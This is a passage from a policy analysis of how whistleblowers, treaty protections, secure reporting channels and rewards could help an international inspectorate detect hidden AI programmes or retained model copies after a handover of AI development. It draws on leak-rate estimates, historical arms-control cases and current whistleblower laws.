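Predicted reporting was about seven times as common as actual reporting. In a 1958 poll, 80 per cent of Americans said they would report secret weapons, and the same discount would reduce that to about 12 per cent. There is no strong reason to think the ratio carries over exactly, but it suggests that a survey of AI staff would overestimate their willingness to report, perhaps by a lot.

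The actual figure of 9.4% is still fairly encouraging on its own. If each of the six people in case A had that chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is about 45%. But the students owed the experimenter nothing, had no colleagues to betray, and risked very little by filling in a form. The six people in case A chose to take part, and reporting would expose their own crime. The experiment also measured a single decision made within minutes, so it can't give an annual rate. An insider who says nothing on the first day may find the delay harder to explain each month, or may become more worried and eventually speak.

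More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026, which shows some willingness to act together. This is weaker evidence that insiders would expose a hidden programme than an actual report would be, because signatories share the risk with hundreds of others and don't have to reveal a secret or accuse a colleague. An insider who reports a hidden programme may be the only one to do so, and must give details that could identify them. Where the names on a letter are public, the organisers of a hidden programme can also avoid recruiting the people who signed.

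The letter is still some reason to think that some people in the workforce would act, which is more than Melman could establish about Soviet engineers. But it does not show how many people willing to act would end up inside a hidden programme.

Willingness to report also depends on what an informant stands to lose. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if the penalties for defecting are low and the rewards high. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies the idea to Edward Snowden, who revealed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. He risked a severe penalty, as Chelsea Manning's punishment for an earlier disclosure had shown, but the rewards turned out to outweigh it. This reasoning is a little circular, since the main evidence that they did so for Snowden is that he went ahead. Thousands of colleagues faced similar penalties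 and stayed silent. Pigden's idea is more useful as a reminder that a government can change the reporting rate by punishing or protecting informants.

### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the leak rate from real cases. He wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon collapse. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed, and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. This gave a lower limit on p, the chance that one person leaks in a year, whether deliberately or by accident.

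| Case | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Grimes's highest rate is about a quarter of the lower illustrative rate of 0.1%, and his lowest is more than 200 times smaller. At his highest rate, the 150 people in case B have about a 4% chance of exposure within a year. At his lowest rate, the chance is 0.06%, and it would take more than 80 years to reach 5%. An inspectorate that accepted the lowest rate would have almost no reason to rely on whistleblowers in a handover, although Grimes concluded that large conspiracies rarely last.

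Both conclusions can follow from the same rate because he mostly considered far larger groups. For a faked moon landing, he assumed 411,000 participants, NASA's peak staff, and found a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

His formula also differs slightly from the one above:

L = 1 - e^(-t(1 - (1 - p)^N))

Here L is the chance of exposure after t years and N is the number of people. The expression 1 - (1 - p)^N is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year. The two are nearly equal when leaks are rare but differ when leaks are common, because a probability cannot exceed one and an average can. For example, 150 people with a leak rate of 1% would average 1.5 leaks a year. His formula gives them a 54% chance of exposure after one year instead of 78%, and it cannot give a group of any size more than 63% after one year.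 At the rates he estimated, the difference hardly affects groups as small as those in cases A and B.

Readers found a different mathematical error soon after publication. Grimes had also modelled groups whose members gradually die or leave, and his curves for these groups showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. A commenter writing as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible, since the chance that a secret has come out by a given date cannot fall over time. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equations and said that his conclusions stood because they rested on groups of constant size.

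The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork. The figure for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, though only hundreds or even tens of people might have been involved. Grimes deliberately chose the high figure so that his estimate would favour the conspirators, but the choice greatly affects the result. If 300 people knew about PRISM, his method gives a rate of about 0.04%, and if 30 knew, about 0.4%. The same historical event would then give either a 6% or a 46% chance of a leak from case B within a year.

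Another objection is that Grimes's rates may instead be too high, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, takes the point about uncounted secrets from the philosopher David Coady and argues that the share of conspiracies that fail is therefore unknown. Grimes recognised that his rates might be too high, but he thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. They may, but he couldn't check, because the size of the correction needed depends on how many secrets are still hidden.

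Robbins also objects that the sample contains no groups of 10 or 20 people, the range that matters for case A. All three cases come from the United States. The journal's handling editor replied to critics in the comments that three estimates were better than none. That seems a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it doesn't justify applying one of the numbers to a handover.

Robbins thinks the estimated rate is absurdly low on its face, given how much people gossip. He is less convincing here, because telling a spouse is a leak in the ordinary sense but doesn't expose the programme if the spouse tells no one else. Hagen notes that outsiders don't know how often this happens.

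The cases may reflect how institutions treated objections more than how willing people were to raise them. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic tests, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. People had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, years before Peter Buxtun brought it to public attention in 1972. In both cases somebody objected long before the date Grimes used. An outside body willing to listen might have learned of the abuses much sooner, so his figures probably understate the reporting rate an inspectorate could achieve with a good channel.

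None of this narrows the range much. A reporting rate anywhere from a few thousandths of a per cent to 1% seems defensible for ordinary employees, but it is doubtful that any single rate applies to a team the violator has chosen.

### What vetting does to the calculation

The formula treats each insider's decision as independent of the others'. Grimes (2021) makes the same assumption about leaks in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The assumption is reasonable for thousands of people who just happen to work for the same agency. But whoever runs a hidden programme picks its members, and may pick them for their loyalty.

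Suppose that half of all teams of 150 are so loyal that no member would ever report, and that in the other half each member has a 1% chance of reporting within a year. A team in the second half then has a 78% chance of producing at least one report that year. An inspectorate that doesn't know which kind of team it faces should put the chance at half that, or 39%.

The loss grows over time. If people decide independently, a 1% reporting rate brings the chance of a report above 99% within five years. If half the teams are loyal, the chance can never pass 50%, however long the inspectorate waits and however many people the teams contain. Averaging the reporting rates across both kinds of team would hide this limit, because the original formula with the 0.5% average gives a 53% chance after one year and near certainty after ten.

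Differences in people's willingness to report can make a leak more likely, provided the violator cannot screen out the most willing. Imagine a team of 150 in which three people each have an even chance of reporting within the year and the other 147 would never do it. The average reporting rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report is 87.5%, higher than if everyone were equally willing. A few unusually conscientious or resentful people can therefore be more useful to an inspectorate than widespread mild unease, but vetting is designed to find such people. If the violator excludes those three, the chance of a report falls to zero, although the team loses only 2% of its members.

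Recruits to a hidden programme would also be self-selected. Scher speculatively estimates that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to roughly 1–10% of its previous level. This would make the programme harder to staff, and those who still joined would be unusually committed or unusually afraid of whoever had recruited them. Hagen points to professional secret-keepers, citing Fletcher Prouty, the US military's liaison with the CIA in the early 1960s. Such people may be much more reliable than the political operatives whose leaks reach the press.

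Vetting makes recruitment harder for the violator. In a small field, the organisers may have to choose between a gifted specialist they don't trust and a trusted one who can't do the job. They must also approach people before they can be sure of them, and anyone who refuses will know the programme exists. The organisers in Case A can largely avoid these problems, because the six people may already know and trust one another, but those in Case B probably can't avoid them entirely.

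Links between people's decisions can also help the inspectorate. One person's report might persuade others to confirm it, or a frightening accident might change a whole team's minds at once. But the inspectorate can't plan for an accident the way the violator can plan its vetting.

### Leaks that came late or changed little

Biopreparat is probably the most discouraging case for anyone who expects large programmes to leak quickly. The Soviet government set it up in the early 1970s as a civilian biotechnology organisation and used it to develop biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention had banned. Some estimates put its staff at 30,000 or more. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they lacked a well-placed witness until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad,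 defected to Britain in 1989.

That is about 15 years. If 30,000 people had known throughout, and a defection had an even chance of happening within that time, the reporting rate would be about 0.00015% per person per year, lower than any of Grimes's estimates. If only 1,000 of them understood the programme well enough to expose it, the rate would be about 0.005%. This higher rate would give case B a less than 1% chance of a leak per year.

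These numbers come from one case, in a state that tightly controlled foreign travel and severely punished disclosure. A laboratory in a democracy could not do the same to its employees. But Biopreparat's staff also had reasons other than fear to stay quiet. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, later said he had believed that the United States had a similar programme, and he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. Even without vetting, such a belief makes people's decisions less independent, because it gives everyone who holds it the same reason to stay silent. AI researchers who believed that a rival had cheated on its own handover might stay silent for the same reason.

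Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's report with the Soviet leadership, which denied it, and Western experts who visited several sites in 1991 met with evasion. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, the year Alibek also left for the West. An inspectorate might therefore have to wait years for an admission after receiving a truthful report.

German rearmament under the Weimar Republic leaked much sooner, with even less effect. The statistician Emil Gumbel wrote the chapter about it in Melman's volume. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force, but from 1925 Germany trained pilots at a secret base in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the two countries' military cooperation, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described it in the German parliament.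 The government fell within days. But the Allied inspectors left Germany the following month, as already arranged, and the base stayed open until 1933.

Under the leak formula, this would count as a success, since insiders talked and the news reached both the public and the Allied powers. But the response failed. The authorities prosecuted people who exposed the army's secrets, and the Allies had little desire for another confrontation. The German case therefore resembles a handover by a state more than one by a private laboratory, whose own government would want to act on the report.

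Hagen similarly argues that many conspiracies in general need only temporary secrecy, because the conspirators may not mind if the truth comes out after they have achieved their aim. A leak also doesn't always settle the question, since outsiders often can't tell a real confession from a false one and the conspirators may need only plausible deniability.

For a handover the time available could be short, because a retained copy works from the first day and doesn't need years of testing as a missile does. If the violator needs only three months to gain a decisive advantage from its programme, the chance that somebody in case B reports the programme within that period is 31% at a reporting rate of 1%, and about 4% at 0.1%. Even after a prompt report, the inspectorate would have only the rest of the three months to check it and persuade governments to act.

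## Treaty protection and safe channels for people who report

An inspectorate has no say in who joins a hidden programme, but it can make reporting less dangerous for the people inside and help their reports get out. Treaty protection deals with the danger. It consists of promises that states make to each other, in the agreement governing the handover, about how they will treat anyone who reports a violation. There are five parts:

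1. Permission to disclose: an insider may lawfully tell the inspectorate about a violation, even if the information is secret.
2. Immunity at home: neither the state nor the employer punishes the insider for doing so.
3. Anonymity: the inspectorate conceals who made the report.
4. Asylum: another state takes in the insider and their family.
5. Void contracts: a non-disclosure agreement has no force against a report.

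A person can have some of these without the others. An engineer with permission to speak may still lose her job, and one with asylum abroad may still face trial if she goes home. Clark and Sohn's clause from the 1950s combined a ban on penalties with asylum. The fifth part has become more important since then because AI researchers sign contracts that forbid them to discuss their work.

### The clauses of a draft agreement

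Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has four clauses on whistleblowers. Under the draft, a technical body would carry out inspections, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the main decisions.

The first clause protects people who in good faith give credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. They can be employees, contractors, officials, suppliers or researchers. The clause also covers relatives and close associates who help with the report or are at risk because of it. The listed violations include concealed chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations, which would cover a hidden programme and an incomplete transfer. A handover treaty would have to add retained copies to the list, including those made before the treaty took effect.

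The treaty would also have to specify who decides whether a report is credible. If the home state's courts do, an unwilling government can call the report baseless and treat the informant as an ordinary leaker. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by certifying the informant's status as soon as it receives the report, though a hostile court might ignore the certificate.

The second clause obliges states to prohibit and prevent retaliation, from dismissal and blacklisting to prosecution, imprisonment and violence. It also voids contract terms that limit a protected disclosure. Ordinary courts could enforce the rule on contracts, because a judge only has to reject the employer's claim, so it should work fairly well when a private laboratory hands over to its own government. The ban on prosecution is much weaker, because the government that would prosecute has to restrain itself. American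 courts often can't apply a treaty promise until Congress passes a law to carry it out, so the United States could join the treaty and leave its secrecy laws unchanged.

People who took part in the violation also risk being prosecuted for it. If one of the six people in case A came forward, a prosecutor could charge her with stealing the model and argue that the charge had nothing to do with her report. Those six may be the only witnesses, so a handover treaty probably needs to give immunity for the offence itself. Competition authorities have a similar policy for price-fixing cartels, under which the first firm to confess can escape punishment. If only the first of the six to report could get immunity, each would have a reason to report before the others.

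The third clause requires the technical body to run secure and confidential reporting channels, with anonymity for those who want it. States must set up domestic channels that connect to them. The technical body can enforce this clause on its own staff, but a state could monitor its own domestic channel to find out who was reporting.

Under the fourth clause, states offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and coordinate safe transit. Other states can keep this promise even if the violator objects, but only once the family has crossed the border. Moving the family first may alert the authorities, while reporting first leaves the family exposed. An engineer in California might solve this problem by taking her family on a short holiday abroad, but an engineer whose government holds her passport could not.

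The draft cites American precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge. A 1949 law allowed in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Such numbers would be ample for informants, since one good witness per programme may be enough. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but according to the draft, states might have to amend or supplement it before it clearly covered people who report AI violations.

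### When the state is unwilling

According to the draft agreement, neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant from their own government, unless that country already had suitable laws. To fill this gap, the draft makes it a violation of the agreement to mistreat a whistleblower or expose one without authority. The Executive Council could then demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or, at the extreme, recommend sabotage or military action.

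These penalties are out of proportion to the arrest of one engineer, so other governments might hesitate to use them. The state could also easily claim that it arrested her for something else. Even if the Council eventually acted, she might already have spent months in prison.

The Council's two founding members would be especially hard to restrain, because inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the Council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure also gives the accused state warning. When another state raises a formal concern, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, time it could also spend looking for the person who talked. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This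 might be enough in case B, because nobody can remove a data centre in a day, but in case A the six people could wipe the drive in an afternoon.

A more serious flaw is that the treaty could expose whistleblowers to the governments they report. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, without filtering, so that each can judge compliance for itself. This is reasonable for power readings and chip registers, but if an American engineer reported an American violation, the technical body would have to send her report to the American government. The whistleblower clause allows the body to reveal an identity only when strictly necessary, but the sharing clause makes no exception for identities. Removing her name would help only if the other details didn't identify her. A handover treaty should set up a separate channel for reports and give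 governments the facts they need without the original text.

Szilard thought no treaty could foresee every evasion, and he would have left the means of inspection for the great powers out of the text. Under his scheme, each power could halt or reverse disarmament if the others failed to convince it that they were complying. Governments would then have an interest in protecting informants, because punishing one would make a government look guilty.

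Rivals in a handover have this leverage only if they can resume their own AI work. It is strongest while they still have their chips and teams, and shrinks as they dismantle them. An outgoing holder that has kept a copy may therefore need to keep its informants quiet only until the others have given up too much to go back. Transferring control in stages, with an amnesty for reports before each stage, would let the inspectorate hear from insiders while their testimony could still change what rivals do.

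### Letters, offices and inspectors in plain clothes

Protection is of little use to an insider who can't reach the inspectorate. The inspectorate could use Melman's test letters to check whether the post is being censored. If a censor stops one letter in 20 at random, 60 test letters give a 95% chance that at least one fails to arrive. If the censor stops only one in 200, the inspectorate needs about 600 letters for the same chance.

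In practice a censor would open the letters and stop those that accused the government, rather than choose at random, so some test letters would have to contain believable accusations and be sent by ordinary people from ordinary post boxes. The inspectorate would also need to know how much mail goes missing anyway, which it could find out by sending similar letters to a hospital or a bank. Even then, the test would not detect a censor who copied each letter, delivered it and visited the writer a week later.

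An inspectorate could test a website in much the same way, by submitting reports from inside the country. This would show that the connection worked, but not that an insider's computer was safe to use. The computers used by people involved in a retained copy or hidden programme would probably belong to the violator.

Walk-in offices like those Rotblat wanted let people report without using the post or a computer, but the police can watch who goes in. Visitors would be safer if they had an innocent reason to be there, such as applying for a visa or registering chips. This would protect a builder or accountant from case B better than a leading researcher, whom the authorities might follow wherever she went.

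Szilard also imagined inspectors whom the police couldn't easily watch. Other countries would employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors, who would carry a badge and be immune from arrest. They would travel the country looking for violations that the public had missed. To reassure the government that they weren't subversives, the international commission would register them and each year reveal the names of a few, chosen at random, for the FBI to follow.

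Szilard gave the inspectors the job of searching, but an insider could also confide in one. If there were 200 inspectors and the commission revealed ten names a year, each inspector would have a 5% chance of being named that year. An insider might accept that risk if she could recognise a real inspector. But a government could send agents with forged badges to catch people willing to talk, and a few well-publicised arrests would make everyone suspicious of real inspectors. Szilard also assumed almost complete disarmament, with no military secrets left to protect. Countries taking part in an AI handover would still have plenty of secrets, so they would be unlikely to accept such inspectors.

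### Regular visits to the inspectorate

Standard tools for private communication, such as the anonymity network Tor, don't protect someone whose computer is compromised or who is on camera while typing. Baker and colleagues, a RAND team, therefore propose in-person visits to a building that the inspectorate has secured. The organisation under inspection would have to send all relevant employees there periodically, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant. All visits would last equally long, because otherwise their length could reveal who had reported something.

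This seems manageable for a laboratory. If 300 technical staff each visited four times a year for half an hour, the inspectorate would spend 600 hours in meetings, less than a third of one person's working year. It would be much harder with large suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so the team suggests limiting visits mainly to the most relevant staff. Other employees could use Tor or similar tools, as long as nobody was watching them closely.

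An organisation could also lie about who its relevant employees are. Inspectors could compare its staff list with publications and social media, test whether visitors know what someone in their job should know, and check that the number of people in each role looks normal. Visitors might also mention that a colleague was missing or that one of the group was an impostor.

In case A, regular visits would give each of the six people a private opportunity to confess, and would bring in the other 294, one of whom might have noticed something. After a handover, many of these people work for the custodian, which has good reason to send them. In case B, visits would reach the 150 members of the hidden programme only if they also held a declared job, because the outgoing holder would be unlikely to list them otherwise. If they didn't, the inspectorate would have to learn of the programme from people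 near it, such as a manager in the declared part of the organisation who has lost staff to a project she can't ask about.

#### Checking the declaration

The RAND team describes a simple way to let an employee check her employer's declarations in confidence. The employer loads the relevant declarations, such as training code and the allocation of computing power between projects, onto a personal computer. The employee reads the parts related to her work while one representative of the employer and one of the inspectorate supervise, neither of whom can see the screen or keyboard.

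The inspectorate also takes a cryptographic hash of the files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. By comparing hashes, the inspectorate can check that the employee saw the same declaration it received elsewhere, without reading the declaration. The inspectorate learns that she reviewed the material, and the employer learns that its secrets stayed on the machine. The employer also can't tell which line made her pause, which makes her harder to intimidate.

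The inventory of models and checkpoints would be the most useful document for a handover. A missing entry would reveal an incomplete transfer. It could also reveal a retained copy, if an engineer remembered sending a checkpoint to a cluster that the inventory leaves out. The inventory would not help if the six people in case A had copied a model that the laboratory properly declared, because the entry for that model would still be correct. In case B, a data-centre manager could compare the declared use of computing power with what she had seen on her shift.

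#### Limits on what an employee may reveal

An employer won't send staff to meet foreign inspectors if the staff might hand over its best ideas. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on limits beforehand. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look for more, but could bring models, data or code only through a system that keeps them confidential. The two sides would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask, and the employer could find out from its staff if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

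That last safeguard could be abused, because an employer that is allowed to ask its staff what the inspectors wanted to know can also ask what the staff told them. It would be safer to let employees take such complaints to a neutral third party and bar the employer from questioning them at all.

The limits would do little harm in case B, because an informant could report that several thousand undeclared chips are in the old warehouse without revealing anything about algorithms. In case A the best evidence is the stolen model itself, which the informant isn't allowed to bring. She could say where the drive is, and inspectors could hash its contents and compare the result with the declared model's hash. A match would prove that the drive held a copy without anybody inspecting the weights. But a thief can defeat this test by changing a single number in the file, so inspectors would also need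 a confidential way to compare nearly identical models.

None of these arrangements can make a well-vetted team talk. A whistleblower programme could operate without the violator's cooperation, but the regular visits would require it. If a state refused the visits, verifiers would go back to watching its letters and offices.

### Thirty whistleblowers

The channels above are designed on the assumption that people want privacy and fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowers behave, using a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and 73% were in the United States. Beri and Baker recorded 58 facts about each case from interviews, news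 reports and academic sources, spending between 90 minutes and three hours per case.

Many results are ranges because some facts were missing. The lower figure is the result if none of the unknown cases had the feature in question, and the upper figure is the result if all of them did.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | at least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | at least 87% |
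| Held a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figure for moral motives is surprisingly high, and whistleblowers have an interest in seeming principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and examining the incentives of colleagues who stayed silent. They also cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though they stood to receive large payments. Motives were often mixed, so someone with a moral motive may also hold a grudge, and an inspectorate shouldn't dismiss a report because the person who made it is angry.

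The sample's bias affects nearly every number in the table. All 30 whistleblowers got their information out, so the data can't show what share of people who know of wrongdoing report it. The data also can't show that moral motives cause people to speak, since colleagues who stayed silent may have had equally strong consciences. Beri and Baker collected some information about such colleagues but found it too sparse to release.

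The lists are also biased towards fame. Somebody who reports anonymously and stays anonymous seldom ends up on a list of notable whistleblowers, so 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. The figure also represents only four people in a sample of 30, which is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 31% among the people on the lists. Stress may also have lowered the figure, because many of the whistleblowers were in great distress and may not have planned carefully. All four who wanted anonymity got it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it and went to prison.

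Bias could have raised or lowered the retaliation figure of 57–67%. Dramatic punishment attracts journalists, which would raise it, but people whose reports came to nothing may have suffered just as much without anyone writing about it. The figure should probably be read as evidence that retaliation is common even in a democracy, not as a forecast for AI staff.

The data on how people reported are perhaps more useful for a handover. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, although at least 83% had gone outside it by their last attempt. If the leadership ordered the violation, an internal first report warns them and identifies the informant before the inspectorate has heard anything. Staff would therefore need to know about the outside channel in advance. Beri and Baker recommend publicity and mandatory training for this purpose, as well as an advice service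 for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Reports may also come too late. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a fraud lasting several years, but a hidden AI programme that needs three months could be finished by then. Regular visits might shorten the delay by giving undecided employees a fixed date to decide by.

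At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Even where an inspectorate can't protect informants, it could address that doubt by confirming that it has received a report and later telling the informant whether it looked into the matter. An anonymous informant could collect the answer at her next visit.

### What protects AI staff today

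No treaty of this kind exists yet, so AI staff depend on national and regional laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) explains that such laws usually protect a disclosure if it concerns the right subject and goes to the right recipient. Many cover only violations of the law. A company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Someone who reports a copy kept after a handover could also be unprotected, if keeping it only breached a contract.

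California passed its own law three months after that report. The table compares it with the European Union's rules and a proposed US federal law.

| Measure | Whom it protects | Who may receive a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Employees of frontier AI developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company |
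| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended by the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Internal channels, national authorities and EU bodies |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Federal regulators, Congress and the employer |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to update the person who reported. However, it protects few of the people who would notice a hidden programme. It covers safety researchers, but probably not construction workers, accountants or technicians from outside firms. Even a safety researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken SB 53 or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A copy of a model on a drive in someone's cupboard might not meet that test, however important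 it was to the handover.

The European directive covers a wider range of people, including colleagues and relatives who could suffer for helping. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an encrypted and anonymous channel for reports in November 2025. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the directive was due to start protecting people who report breaches of the Act in August 2026. But a report of a secret copy would qualify only if keeping the copy breached European law, and the Act's rules are mostly about the risks of models that companies put on the market.

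The American bill comes closest to case A. As introduced, it would protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. Employers could not make staff sign away this protection. The bill would seem to cover an engineer who reported seeing a colleague copy the weights.

All three measures send reports to domestic or European authorities, and none names an international inspectorate as a recipient. This is a minor problem when a laboratory hands over to its own government, because the attorney general or a federal agency can act on the report and tell the inspectorate. It is more serious when the government is the outgoing holder, because the law then directs the informant to the organisation she wants to report.

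### When the project is secret

A government project would probably be classified, which weakens these protections further. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Whistleblower Protection Act, the main American law for federal employees, does not cover the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which have separate laws. Those laws let people bring classified complaints to approved recipients such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. Giving the same information to a foreign or international inspector could be a crime. The European directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

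Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised American project give its staff a dissent channel modelled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety. There, a panel of three people, preferably from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A surrogate can present the case so that the objector stays anonymous, and the objector can appeal. The process has to resolve objections, whereas some other agencies only promise to pass them on.

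It is unclear whether American law would protect people who used such a channel. The federal Office of Special Counsel has called the question "untested". A 2013 law protects contractors, who might make up much of the project's staff, if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A handover treaty could use a simpler test and protect any report that the outgoing holder had kept something back, so nobody would have to argue about how dangerous it was.

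The dissent channel would suit an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe and trusts the leadership to listen. It could also expose a retained copy that a few employees had made without permission, as in case A. It would fail in case B if the leadership had ordered the hidden programme, since the panel, the board and the officials above them all belong to the outgoing holder. The surrogate would still be useful if he could speak to the inspectorate, but he would need a security clearance to hear the complaint, and the government could revoke it.

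Secrecy can also cover information from before the project began. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private person produces it. The draft agreement cites this law as a precedent for restricting AI research. If the United States treated frontier AI the same way, an engineer's knowledge of where her old company stored its checkpoints could become a state secret on the day the government took over. She would then need the custodian's permission to help the inspectorate, even if the custodian did not want to hide anything.

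States could deal with this before the transfer by declassifying a short list of subjects: which models existed, where the copies were, who had access and who left to work on something else. Inspectors need little more than that to begin an investigation. None of it explains how to build a model, so an honest outgoing holder would lose very little by agreeing. A dishonest holder could also agree, then prosecute an informant for going outside the list, so the waiver should cover honest mistakes about what the list covers.

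## Rewards for reporting, and telling true reports from false

Immunity, asylum and safe channels reduce what an informant stands to lose. Adding a reward might raise the reporting rate among insiders who would like to talk but can't afford to. It might also attract people with nothing true to report, so the inspectorate would have to tell true reports from false ones.

### What a reward has to outweigh

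An engineer who reports a hidden programme may lose her job and be unable to find another in her small field. If the outgoing holder is a state, she may have to leave her country for good, and relatives who stay behind may be in danger. Whistleblowers often suffer badly even in ordinary business. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied employees who had exposed large frauds at American companies. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

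Suppose the engineer values the rest of her career in AI at $3 million and thinks that reporting has a 50% chance of ending it. Her expected loss is $1.5 million. If the inspectorate pays only for reports it can confirm, and she puts the chance of that at 40%, the reward has to be at least $3.75 million for money alone to persuade her. Legal protection that cut her risk to 20% would lower that to $1.5 million. Most whistleblowers have moral reasons too, so a smaller sum may be enough.

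Reports are especially hard to confirm in case A, where six people have kept a copy of the model and could wipe the drive before inspectors arrive. If the engineer put the chance of confirmation at 10%, and her risk were still 50%, she would need a reward of $15 million.

Leading researchers may earn too much for any reward to tempt them. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An electrician or accountant earns far less, and could retire on a sum that would matter little to a star researcher. Rewards therefore seem better suited to case B, where the 150 people running a hidden programme depend on many such workers.

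The violator can also pay people to keep quiet, but it has to pay everyone who knows enough to keep them silent, because the inspectorate needs only one of them to report. If the reward is $10 million and insiders think a report has a 50% chance of being confirmed, the violator has to offer each of them about $5 million to match the expected reward. That comes to $30 million in case A and $750 million in case B.

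### Szilard's million dollars

In 1961 Szilard proposed paying one million dollars (more than $10 million in today's money) to anyone who disclosed a major violation of a disarmament treaty. In Rotblat's account, the accused government would pay the reward and get the money back if the information proved wrong. In Szilard's paper for the Pugwash meeting, the American award would come from a presidential contingency fund. The informant would owe no income tax on it and could take it abroad without currency restrictions.

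A government that funds rewards for exposing it gives other states some reason to think it has nothing to hide. But a government that is cheating has a strong reason not to pay, and it could also block rewards offered by anyone else, as Portnoy feared. States could avoid this by depositing the money in a third country before the handover and letting only the inspectorate release it, though the informant would still have to get out of her own country to spend it.

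The refund is harder to make fair. Paying early helps an informant who has to flee at once, but she may have spent the money by the time inspectors decide she was wrong. Inspectors who find an empty cupboard also can't tell whether it never held a drive or somebody moved the drive last week. If informants had to repay the money whenever inspectors found nothing, honest ones would bear the risk that the violator had hidden the evidence well. It would probably be better to pay an informant's living expenses immediately and the rest after inspectors confirm her report.

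Szilard also noticed that people who keep looking for hidden bombs and never find any will stop looking. This was one of his reasons for proposing the game of hidden bombs. If an inspectorate ran a similar game with harmless models, each payment would also show the staff that the inspectorate keeps its promises.

### The SEC's programme

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known working reward programme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the commission to pay people who voluntarily supply original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of over $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Scher puts the total paid since 2010 at over $2 billion and considers the programme a direct model for rewarding reports of secret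 AI projects.

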